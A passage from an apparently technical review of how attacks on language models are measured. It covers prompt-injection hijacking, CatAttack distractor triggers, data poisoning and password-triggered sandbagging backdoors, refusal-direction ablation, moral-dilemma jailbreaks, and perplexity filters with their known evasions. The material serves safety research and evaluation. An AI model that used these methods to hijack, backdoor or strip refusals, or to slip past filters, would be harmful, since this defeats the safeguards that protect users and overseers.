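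An assistant can also do both the user's task and the attacker's. This may well be the most dangerous result, since a user who gets what they asked for has little reason to check what else happened. If the assistant does neither task, the attacker has spoiled the answer without taking control, which is a functional failure but not a hijack.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a simpler test of the same kind. The model receives a maths problem along with a marked block of text that it should ignore, and the attacker writes inside the block. In one version the attacker wants the model to output 42 instead of solving the problem. If the model gives the correct answer, it has resisted the attack, and if it gives 42, the attacker has hijacked it. Any other number is a functional failure, because the attack confused the model without controlling it. A test that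 only marked answers as right or wrong would lump the hijack together with the confusion. (The tester does have to leave out problems whose real answer is 42.)

Semantic risk also includes leaks of hidden instructions. One way to measure these leaks is to put a random string in the system prompt and search the model's answers for that string. An exact search misses leaks that the model has translated or paraphrased, so the measured rate is a minimum for the true rate.

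### Wrong and useless answers

For functional risk, the natural measure is how much accuracy the model loses. If $A_0$ is its accuracy without the attack and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the relative drop is

$$D = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points, or a relative drop of 25%, since the model gets a quarter fewer answers right.

The share of wrong answers under attack is a poor measure of an attack's success. *DecepChain* (2025), a study of backdoors that make a model reason plausibly towards a wrong answer, points out that a model may do badly on very hard problems anyway. Suppose it solves 10% of them normally and 9% when the trigger is present. Counting wrong answers gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 91%, but the relative drop in accuracy is only 10%, and on a small set of problems that drop could be due to chance.

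In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of this kind in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their method, CatAttack, searches for short pieces of text that make a model get a maths problem wrong without changing the problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the team searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then tried the results on a stronger one from the same company, DeepSeek R1.

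The test started with 2,000 problems and excluded the 382 that V3 got wrong without any attack. A second language model rewrote each of the other 1,618 up to 20 times, and an automated judge compared V3's answers with the correct one. The search found 574 rewritten problems that V3 got wrong, a success rate of 35%. R1's answers to about 114 of these were also marked wrong.

The researchers then checked the successes against R1 by hand, which gives rare evidence of judge error in practice. Only 60% of the rewritten problems kept their original meaning, and the rest might have had a different right answer. R1 had answered about 80% of the problems that kept their meaning incorrectly, which implies that only about half of the automatically counted successes were genuine.

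The researchers took three triggers from the genuine cases that could be attached to any problem: general advice, unrelated trivia, and a question hinting at a wrong number. They tested these on 225 new problems with R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They also recorded how often an answer became much longer than the original, which takes more time and money even if the answer is right. These results are from the first version of the paper, published in March 2025; a second version followed in July.

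| Model | Errors with any of the three triggers | Baseline errors | Answers over 1.5 times original length | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 8.0% | about 2.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | Not given | Not given | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Not given | Not given | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

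Rajeev and colleagues report that R1's errors tripled, which is equivalent to its accuracy falling from 98.5% to 95.5%, a relative drop of about 3%. The error ratio is more useful to someone who needs the model to be almost never wrong, while the drop in accuracy gives a better idea of how many users would notice.

The combined figure has a more serious flaw. It counts the attack as a success on a problem if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If the baseline of 1.5% is the error rate for a single run, and if errors fall independently, three runs with no trigger would produce at least one error on $1 - 0.985^3$, or 4.4%, of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8%. Both are very close to the reported results. Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, which would lower the rate expected by chance, but the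 combined rates are still weak evidence that the triggers had any effect.

The results for single triggers are a fairer comparison. On R1 the three triggers multiplied errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and on the smaller model by 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24. If the results list the triggers in the order the paper introduces them, the trivia had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The counts are also small, since 3% of 225 problems is about seven. The experiment makes it plausible that irrelevant text can raise a reasoning model's error rate, but it doesn't establish a threefold rise, and models have changed a good deal since early 2025.

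The figures for length have a similar weakness. A reasoning model may write much more on one run than on the next by chance, and the table of slowdowns doesn't include repeated runs without a trigger.

### Poisoned training data

To measure poisoning, researchers have to train models on poisoned data, so few have done it at scale. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did so in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Larger models train on more data, so they would be much harder to poison if the attacker needed a fixed percentage.

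Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each of the 24 combinations from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

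They measured success by perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. For 300 test prompts, the researchers compared text generated with the trigger and without it. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was by then noticeably degraded.

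The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect. Within the range tested, this is strong evidence that the attack's success depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest model was small compared with leading commercial ones, and the result could change at greater scale.

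Perplexity is a suitable measure for an attack that makes a model produce gibberish, because gibberish is hard to predict and no judge has to interpret the text. It would not work for a backdoor that made the model give fluent but wrong medical advice, since fluent text has low perplexity whether or not it is true.

Souly and colleagues had to redefine ASR for a second set of experiments, in which the trigger made the openly released model Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) switch from English to German. ASR became the share of triggered answers that changed language. To check the backdoor's precision, they also measured clean accuracy, the share of answers to prompts without the trigger that stayed in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger. Without these checks, a model that always wrote German would appear to have a perfect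 backdoor.

In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. They scored this ethical failure with a judge model using a simplified form of the StrongREJECT instructions. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They therefore evaluated the same technique with a measure of gibberish, a check for language or a judge of harmful compliance, depending on what the attacker wanted.

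Souly and colleagues don't show that an attacker could poison a finished product this way. In their German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### How ALKALI scores its prompts

ALKALI measures all three kinds of failure by attack success rate (ASR), which Khanna and colleagues define as the percentage of prompts that get past a model's refusal and produce an answer that breaks policy. They detect refusals with keywords and simple classifier rules, and people check the ambiguous answers. This is a reasonable if dated way to score jailbreaks, but it can't work for attacks on performance, because a wrong answer is neither a refusal nor a breach of policy.

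Take a harmless maths question with a misleading sentence added. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse.

| Answer | Did the attack degrade performance? | Score if every non-refusal counts as a success | Score if success also needs a breach of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Success | Failure |
| Wrong | Yes | Success | Failure |
| Refusal | Yes, since the user gets no answer | Failure | Failure |

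Under either reading, the correct answer and the wrong one get the same score. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, a defence that made the model refuse every maths question would reduce the ASR for this attack to zero, but it would also make the model useless for maths.

Khanna and colleagues nevertheless report success rates for functional attacks. For Vicuna-1.5, an older open model, they give an attack success rate of 60.9% for "degradation" and 62.4% for "poison", compared with 71.4% for jailbreaks. The protocol describes no answer key and no run of the same questions without the attack, so it is unclear what the first two figures measure. All nine attack categories in that breakdown fall between 59% and 72%. The model might be about equally weak everywhere, but scoring that mostly picked up a general tendency not to refuse would also produce similar figures. The figures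 also can't show whether ethical, semantic and functional failures vary independently, because a shared measure could make their rates rise and fall together even if the underlying weaknesses were unrelated.

The protocol isn't much better suited to hijacking. Khanna and colleagues give models with built-in safety training a neutral system message that tells them to be a helpful assistant. This message contains no secret to leak and no specific task to replace, so a test of hijacking works only if the prompt includes its own task. Even then, the tester would have to check which task the model did, which a search for refusals doesn't show.

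Answers in ALKALI also stop at 512 tokens. This is enough for most jailbreaks, but a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1, one of the models tested, may well need more to solve a maths problem. Anyone who added an answer key to ALKALI without raising this limit could mistake an unfinished answer for a successful attack.

The ALKALI paper also has reproducibility problems. The main text and the appendix list different sets of models, and the appendix's list leaves out Vicuna even though a later table there gives results for it. The appendix's breakdown is supposed to cover 21 models and twelve kinds of attack, but the table covers only one model and nine kinds. A proper functional test would run each question several times with the attack and several times without it, and mark the answers against an answer key. ALKALI's prompts might still be useful for such a test if someone wrote the key.

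### What a low score leaves open

Schwinn and colleagues define robustness in terms of the worst case. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the quantity of interest is

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use and $d$ measures how far the output moves. Any attack that works proves that the worst case is at least that bad. An attack that fails proves very little, since a better one may exist. A benchmark can therefore show that a model is vulnerable, and it can compare models under the same attacks, but it can't show that a model is safe.

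Earlier research on image classifiers defined both terms clearly. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly, and an attack succeeded if the label changed. Neither term is clear for language models. A jailbreak may share hardly any words with the plain request, so $C(x)$ has no obvious limit, and no simple formula for $d$ captures a change in meaning. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated attacks were still less effective than skilled human attackers in early 2025, so benchmarks built on such attacks probably overestimated robustness.

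Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to work on narrower problems with measurable results. A good example is testing whether a model still solves maths problems correctly under attack, because its answers can be marked right or wrong without agreeing on a definition of harm. The drawback is that researchers may study what is easy to score instead of what matters most. Schwinn and colleagues accept that broad assessments are still necessary and offer the narrow ones as a complement.

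They also favour open models and methods that others can repeat, but this openness conflicts with security. MLCommons keeps its attack texts secret so that nobody can misuse them. Secrecy also stops developers from training a model on the test, which would raise its score without making it much safer against new attacks. However, outsiders then have to trust the organisation that runs the test.

Even a very low ASR may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs ten cents, the expected cost of one success is $10.

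Some testers now measure this cost directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. But the leaderboard covers only forbidden content. A similar price for hijacking would have to include the cost of getting the attacker's text to the assistant, which could be almost nothing for an email and a lot for a page on a well-guarded website.

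## Whether models represent the kinds of failure separately

Attack success rates only measure what a model writes, so they can't show whether it represents ethical, semantic and functional failures separately. If "orthogonal" is meant geometrically, the model's directions for ethical attacks and for hijacking should be at right angles. Researchers have studied such directions mostly for refusal, which is easy to see in a model's answers.

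### How researchers find and test a direction

The usual method is the difference of means. Researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful requests $H$ and harmless requests $B$, and record the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at the same layer and token position. They then subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

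Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference $r$ would be (4, 0), which points along the first axis.

A difference between averages is only a correlation. If the harmful requests are also longer or about different topics, $r$ will reflect those differences too. Researchers therefore change the activations to test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. Removing the direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, so (4.5, 3) becomes (0, 3). If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on that component. Adding $r$ to the activation of a harmless request moves it towards the harmful average. If the model then refuses, adding $r$ was enough to cause the refusal.

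Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016. Unrelated directions are therefore usually nearly at right angles, and a cosine of 0.5 indicates considerable overlap.

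### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both tests to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used 32 more of each to choose the most effective one. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

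Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models they studied are now old, but researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a direction in much the same way from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks the direction by adding and removing it.

A direction that controls refusal need not be the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), searched for whole cones of directions that control it. A cone here contains every direction that can be made by adding a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

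$$v = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

They drew 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing them. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found effective cones with up to five dimensions.

This is good evidence that many directions can control refusal, but it doesn't show that a model has five refusal mechanisms. The search forces the basis vectors to be perpendicular so that it doesn't find the same direction twice, but this doesn't guarantee that they are independent, because later layers can combine perpendicular directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, attributes a similar point to Wollschläger and colleagues, that identifying distinct mechanisms requires attention to nonlinear as well as linear effects.

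Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, examined how Llama 3 8B's activations shifted when they trained it to refuse jailbreaks. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal, and smaller ones that corresponded to features such as role play and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions could strengthen or weaken the dominant one, even though the directions were perpendicular. Directions for hijacking and jailbreaks could affect each other in the same way, even if they turned out to be perpendicular.

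In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. One set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy formed one cluster, and those for inability and missing information formed another.

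Joad and colleagues call these directions geometrically distinct, but the directions also have a good deal in common, since a cosine of 0.5 is about thirty times what two random directions would typically have. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because most of the sets used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from different sets gives the results a shared component. The differences may partly reflect topic, since prompts about hate speech and prompts with missing details differ in more than the reason for declining them.

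The directions were much more alike in their effects. Joad and colleagues added each one in turn while the model answered 200 test prompts. Whichever direction they used, the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that involved inability or missing information. The model therefore doesn't rely on the same direction for every kind of refusal.

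Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. They found a core of features shared across the kinds of refusal, and others specific to a topic or style. This fits both results, since the shared core could give the added directions a similar effect while the specialised features changed the wording.

### Harmfulness and refusal

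The term "refusal direction" is used for directions derived from several kinds of comparison. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests, so the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares requests that the model refused with requests that it didn't, which fits the name better.

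According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. They showed, by changing the activations, that the two directions belong to separable mechanisms. A jailbreak could therefore stop a model from refusing without removing the internal signal that the request was harmful. A probe that monitors the model might be able to use that signal.

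Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, traced what happens to these signals when an attacker presents a harmful request as a moral dilemma. The attack makes refusal look like the worse choice, which exploits the model's ability to weigh competing harms. A model that accepts this reasoning may then supply harmful details to remain consistent. A filter that blocked all discussion of moral dilemmas would also block legitimate questions from philosophy students and doctors.

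Chua and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then calculated the gap

$$\Delta^{(l)} = D^{(l)}_{\text{direct}} - D^{(l)}_{\text{dilemma}}$$

where $D^{(l)}$ is the share of harmful prompts detected at layer $l$, either asked directly or presented as dilemmas. The early layers gave a strong signal for the dilemmas, but it weakened in the middle layers. At the same time, harmful and harmless dilemmas became hard to tell apart.

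They also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For direct harmful requests, tokens that begin a refusal remained probable throughout. For dilemmas in Llama, the probability of these tokens rose briefly, then fell and stayed low from about layer 16 to layer 30.

Two independent methods suggest that the refusal signal weakens in the middle layers. It is less clear that the early layers detect harm. Chua and colleagues say that the model detects harm early, but also that models detect the framing of a dilemma rather than the harm underneath. If harmless dilemmas also activate the early probe, it may be responding more to the talk of terrible consequences than to the attacker's aim. It is therefore important to compare harmful and harmless dilemmas in the early layers.

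Over the course of successful attacks, both models' last-layer activations came to point strongly along the refusal direction, yet the models still gave harmful answers. Chua and colleagues explain that intermediate layers determine the tokens before the safety signal returns. This is hard to accept as stated, because a model calculates its token probabilities only after the last layer. More likely, the refusal direction doesn't measure refusal well at that layer.

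Their defence, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), acts before and during the drop in the signal. It trains the model to respond in one of two ways. The model helps normally with a harmless request, but if acting on a request would cause harm, it discusses the ethical question without giving usable instructions. A small classifier, called the gate, reads an early layer and estimates whether the request has a harmful purpose. From a later layer onwards, small trainable matrices called adapters alter the model's calculations according to the gate's estimate:

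$$y = W_0x + \big(g(x) + \epsilon\big)\,a(x)$$

Here $W_0x$ is the original model's calculation, $a(x)$ is the adapter's contribution, $g(x)$ is the gate's estimate between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a minimum strength the developer can set. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an estimate of 0.9 gives the adapter 95% of its full strength, while an estimate of 0.02 gives it 7%.

Chua and colleagues train the gate first and penalise it for reacting to harmless requests. They then freeze it and train the adapters. Training both together could teach the gate to stay closed, since that would avoid the losses caused by the adapters.

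They report that ERR gives robust protection against reasoning-based attacks while keeping the model useful. They add that with $\epsilon = 0$ and a fully closed gate, the model behaves exactly as it did before. This holds only approximately, because the gate's formula never gives exactly zero. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero would also let an attacker who fooled the gate switch off most of the defence. The training examples come from the same kind of dilemma attack, so a convincing test would need attacks designed to fool the gate.

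### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Evidence is mixed on whether different jailbreaks work in similar ways inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery derived a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, quite different classes less effective. They suggested that successful jailbreaks may share a mechanism, possibly the suppression of a harmfulness signal.

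Kirch and colleagues (2024) found a less unified picture in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on activations to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes could be accurate on methods seen in training but often failed on new ones. The researchers concluded that different methods exploit different, partly nonlinear features of a prompt.

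These results are compatible, because different attacks could start differently but end by weakening the same refusal signal. A probe trained on the earlier differences would then transfer poorly, while a change to the shared signal would work against many attacks. Some other studies support this account. Arditi and colleagues found that gibberish suffixes stop the refusal direction from spreading through the model, and Chua and colleagues found a weakened refusal signal for fluent moral dilemmas. How the signal weakens still seems to vary by model. In successful dilemma attacks, the signal in Llama's middle layers grew before it fell, while in Mistral it declined steadily.

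If different jailbreak techniques all end by weakening refusal, protecting refusal directly would be more practical than training a detector for each technique. However, all of this evidence concerns jailbreaks. A planted instruction to write a harmless poem may succeed without weakening refusal.

### Hijacking and deliberate underperformance

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compared indirect prompt injection with sandbagging, in which fine-tuning makes a model deliberately perform below its ability unless the prompt contains a password. These attacks correspond more closely to semantic and functional risk. The researchers tested six models, from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on prompt injection, but only two, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on sandbagging, although they describe the study as covering six models under two attacks.

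They used persistent homology, a way of describing the shape of a set of points at different scales. Each activation is a point, and the method connects every pair of points closer than a distance $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ grows, groups join up, and loops appear and then fill in. The method records the distances at which each group or loop appears and disappears. Loops that persist over a wide range of distances reflect large features in the arrangement, while many short-lived loops reflect small details.

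Attacked inputs tended to produce more scattered activations with fewer loops, and those loops appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the points are further apart. The pattern was fairly consistent across the six models, but the number of loops followed no clear trend in Llama 3 70B and rose instead of falling in the last layer of the smallest model. A simple classifier using these measurements separated normal data from attacked data with 100% accuracy.

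That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The classifier judged samples of 4,096 activations at a time, so it couldn't classify a single prompt as clean or attacked. Fay and colleagues drew 64 such samples per class, or 262,144 activations, from a dataset of a little over 62,000 examples. The samples must therefore overlap heavily, and many of the same activations probably appeared in both training and testing. Simpler linear classifiers also did well on individual activations from Mistral. One reached 99.5% in the first layer and 100% in the other layers they reported, so telling clean inputs from attacked ones doesn't require the more elaborate method.

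The experiment also can't cleanly separate semantic risk from ethical risk. Many of the injected instructions came from collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so the pattern could reflect harmful content, a conflict between instructions or both. In the sandbagging test, the two conditions differed in whether the password was present as well as in how well the model performed. The test's questions were also modelled on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, which ties them to ethical risk too.

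The model may represent two attacks differently even if both show the same pattern when compared with normal inputs. Fay and colleagues compared each attack with normal inputs, but their main comparisons don't test whether activations distinguish hijacking from underperformance.

They did find that injections the model carried out or ignored had more varied activations in the middle layers than clean inputs did, while injections it refused fell into a more compact region. Some of the geometry may therefore depend on the model's response as well as the type of attack.

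### AVQI and "latent camouflage"

Khanna and colleagues argue instead that jailbreak answers succeed because their activations lie close to those of safe answers, even though their content is harmful. They call this "latent camouflage". Their Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (AVQI) measures how well a model separates safe, unsafe and jailbreak answers.

The index first combines the activations from all layers into one vector per answer, using a learned weight for each layer. For each class it calculates a centre $\mu$, an average distance from that centre $\sigma$, and a diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its points. It then uses density-based separation (DBS) for pairs of classes and the Dunn index (DI) for all three:

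$$\mathrm{DBS}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert}{\sigma_A+\sigma_B}, \qquad \mathrm{DI} = \frac{\min_{i\neq j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert}{\max_k \mathrm{diam}(C_k)}$$

Higher values of both mean better separation. The raw index turns them upside down, so a higher AVQI means a more vulnerable model:

$$\mathrm{AVQI} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}(S,U)}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}(S,J)}\right)+\frac{1}{\mathrm{DI}}$$

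where $S$, $U$ and $J$ are the safe, unsafe and jailbreak answers. Suppose each class has an average spread of 1 and a diameter of 4, and all three centres are 4 apart. Training then moves the safe answers twice as far from the others and brings the unsafe and jailbreak answers together.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from safe to unsafe | 4 | 8 |
| Distance from safe to jailbreak | 4 | 8 |
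| Distance from unsafe to jailbreak | 4 | 1 |
| DBS, both pairs | 2 | 4 |
| Dunn index | 1 | 0.25 |
| AVQI | 1.5 | 4.25 |

The safe answers are now better separated, yet the model's AVQI nearly triples, indicating greater vulnerability. The Dunn index uses the smallest distance between any two classes, including unsafe and jailbreak, which the researchers' defence GRACE deliberately draws together. Moving safe and jailbreak answers apart could still improve the score if they started out as the closest pair. Khanna and colleagues report that adding the merging step lowered AVQI from 48.2 to 24.3, which could happen if the classes also became more compact. Counting only distances from the safe class would be a sensible correction. In the example, AVQI would then fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

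The published values of DBS also contradict its definition. In the paper's second version, the cluster centres of the safe and unsafe answers after ordinary DPO training are 5.16 apart, with a DBS of 0.31, while the safe and jailbreak centres are only 0.57 apart, with a DBS of 2.51. The closer pair has the higher separation score. Both values could fit the definition only if the unsafe answers were more than 70 times as spread out as either of the other classes.

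The numbers make sense if spread is divided by distance instead. The combined spreads are then about 1.6 and 1.4, and the values after GRACE also give 1.4. This inverted ratio is part of the Davies–Bouldin score, an older measure with the same initials, for which lower values are better. The same group used that score in its Alignment Quality Index, presented at the EMNLP 2025 conference, which also assesses how well a model's activations separate safe from unsafe content. The two measures may have been confused, although elsewhere the AVQI paper follows its own definition and treats a rise in DBS from 1.01 to 3.81 as an improvement.

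The mistake could affect results if the inverted values went into the index. The pair 0.57 apart would add only $1/2.51$, or 0.4, before averaging, while the well-separated pair would add 3.2. The index would then give a better score to pairs that are close together, when it should penalise them.

A third problem is that the ranking of 21 models includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude. AVQI requires activations from every layer, but these models' public services return only text and, in some cases, token probabilities. Khanna and colleagues say they evaluated closed models through official services and took the AVQI scores from the same runs as the attack success rates. They couldn't have calculated AVQI for these models that way. They may have passed the answers through an open model, but that would measure the open model's activations.

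The closed models could distort the other scores as well, because Khanna and colleagues rescale the results so that the best model scores 0 and the worst 100. If three models have raw scores of 2, 3 and 6, their scaled scores are 0, 25 and 100. Adding a fourth model with a raw score of 12 changes their scaled scores to 0, 10 and 40. A scaled score of 0 means only that a model was the best in the group, so it could still be easy to attack.

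The choice of data and layers creates further uncertainty. To train the layer weights, Khanna and colleagues took safe answers from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unsafe ones from a collection of toxic text, and jailbreak answers from ALKALI. These groups differ in topic and format as well as safety, and the researchers acknowledge that using separate datasets may introduce confounding signals. They also train the weights to increase the separation that AVQI later measures. The score depends heavily on how they combine the layers. In their comparison, using only the last layer gave an AVQI of 58.1, averaging layers 12 to 20 gave 34.6, and using the learned weights gave 24.3.

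Latent camouflage is still plausible in a narrower form. Chua and colleagues found that harmful and harmless dilemmas overlapped in the middle layers, roughly as the idea predicts. But Zhao and colleagues found that a harm signal can remain after a successful jailbreak, and Fay and colleagues found that simple classifiers easily recognised prompts containing injections. Whether an attack looks safe inside a model seems to depend on the layer, the token and the examples used for comparison. AVQI reduces all of this to one number, and its current results are poor evidence for a general blind spot.

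### From refusal directions to the three risks

Researchers have found several directions within ethical risk, but this is little evidence of whether ethical, semantic and functional risks are separate. If each distinct direction counted as a dimension of risk, refusal alone would have many more than three. Pan and colleagues' directions for role play and hypothetical stories also match attack techniques, which can be used for any of the three aims.

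The 11 sets studied by Joad and colleagues cover a wider range, but they still concern reasons for a model to decline a request. A model that says it lacks the information to answer may be working correctly. Wrongly refusing a harmless request is closer to a functional failure, because the user gets no useful answer. None of the sets tests whether the model follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

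A direct test would create three attacked versions of the same ordinary tasks. One would seek forbidden content without replacing the user's instructions, one would replace the instructions with a harmless task, and one would make the answer wrong without giving a new instruction. Researchers could compute a direction for each version and compare the angles between these directions with the angles between directions from two halves of the same version. They could then remove each direction in turn and measure all three failures. If removing each direction reduced only the corresponding failure, the model would be using separate mechanisms.

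Functional failure would probably be the hardest to test this way. Refusal is a recognisable behaviour, but answers can be wrong for many reasons, such as a misleading number, a poisoned example or a missed step in a calculation. These errors may share no direction, in which case functional risk would be a useful category for testers but not a single dimension inside the model.

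## Filters on inputs and outputs

A surface defence handles only text, but it can check very different properties of that text. Some filters check form, such as whether a prompt ends in an improbable string of characters. Others check meaning, such as whether a message asks for help with a crime. Researchers call both "surface" defences because of where they act. If a filter for form misses an attack, that is therefore little evidence that a classifier for meaning would miss it too.

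### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter targets the gibberish that automated search tends to produce. It uses the same measure that Souly and colleagues applied to the output of poisoned models, but calculates it for the prompt, and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold. If a language model assigns the prompt's $n$ tokens the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the formula reduces to

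$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

If the four tokens of a fluent phrase have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is $0.001^{-1/4}$, or about 5.6. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of about 1,780. A threshold of 1,000 separates the two, and that value is realistic. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of the suffixes from Zou and colleagues' gradient-based search scored above 1,000.

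Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is only loosely related to what it means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives example scores from GPT-2, an early small model. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would easily pass the first two, despite their opposite meanings, and block the third for a typing error.

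Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can also hide a short piece of gibberish. If 100 fluent tokens with a perplexity of 20 precede 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt scores only about 50. The usual remedy is to score a sliding window of tokens and use the highest result, which here would be about 5,000. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) reports that Liao and Sun defeated perplexity filters by repeating the prompt or the suffix, presumably because repeated text is easy for a model to predict and so lowers the score.

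In Google's tests on its Gemini models, perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an automated search that produced unreadable text, and poorly against one that produced readable text (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so the filter may block them by mistake. Google tested the filter against hijacking, whereas Alon and Kamfonas studied jailbreaks. But a filter that checks the form of text works in much the same way whatever the attacker wants, and is weak against readable attacks in both cases. The CatAttack triggers that Rajeev and colleagues added to maths problems are ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter would probably let them through too.

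### Rewording, noise and majority votes

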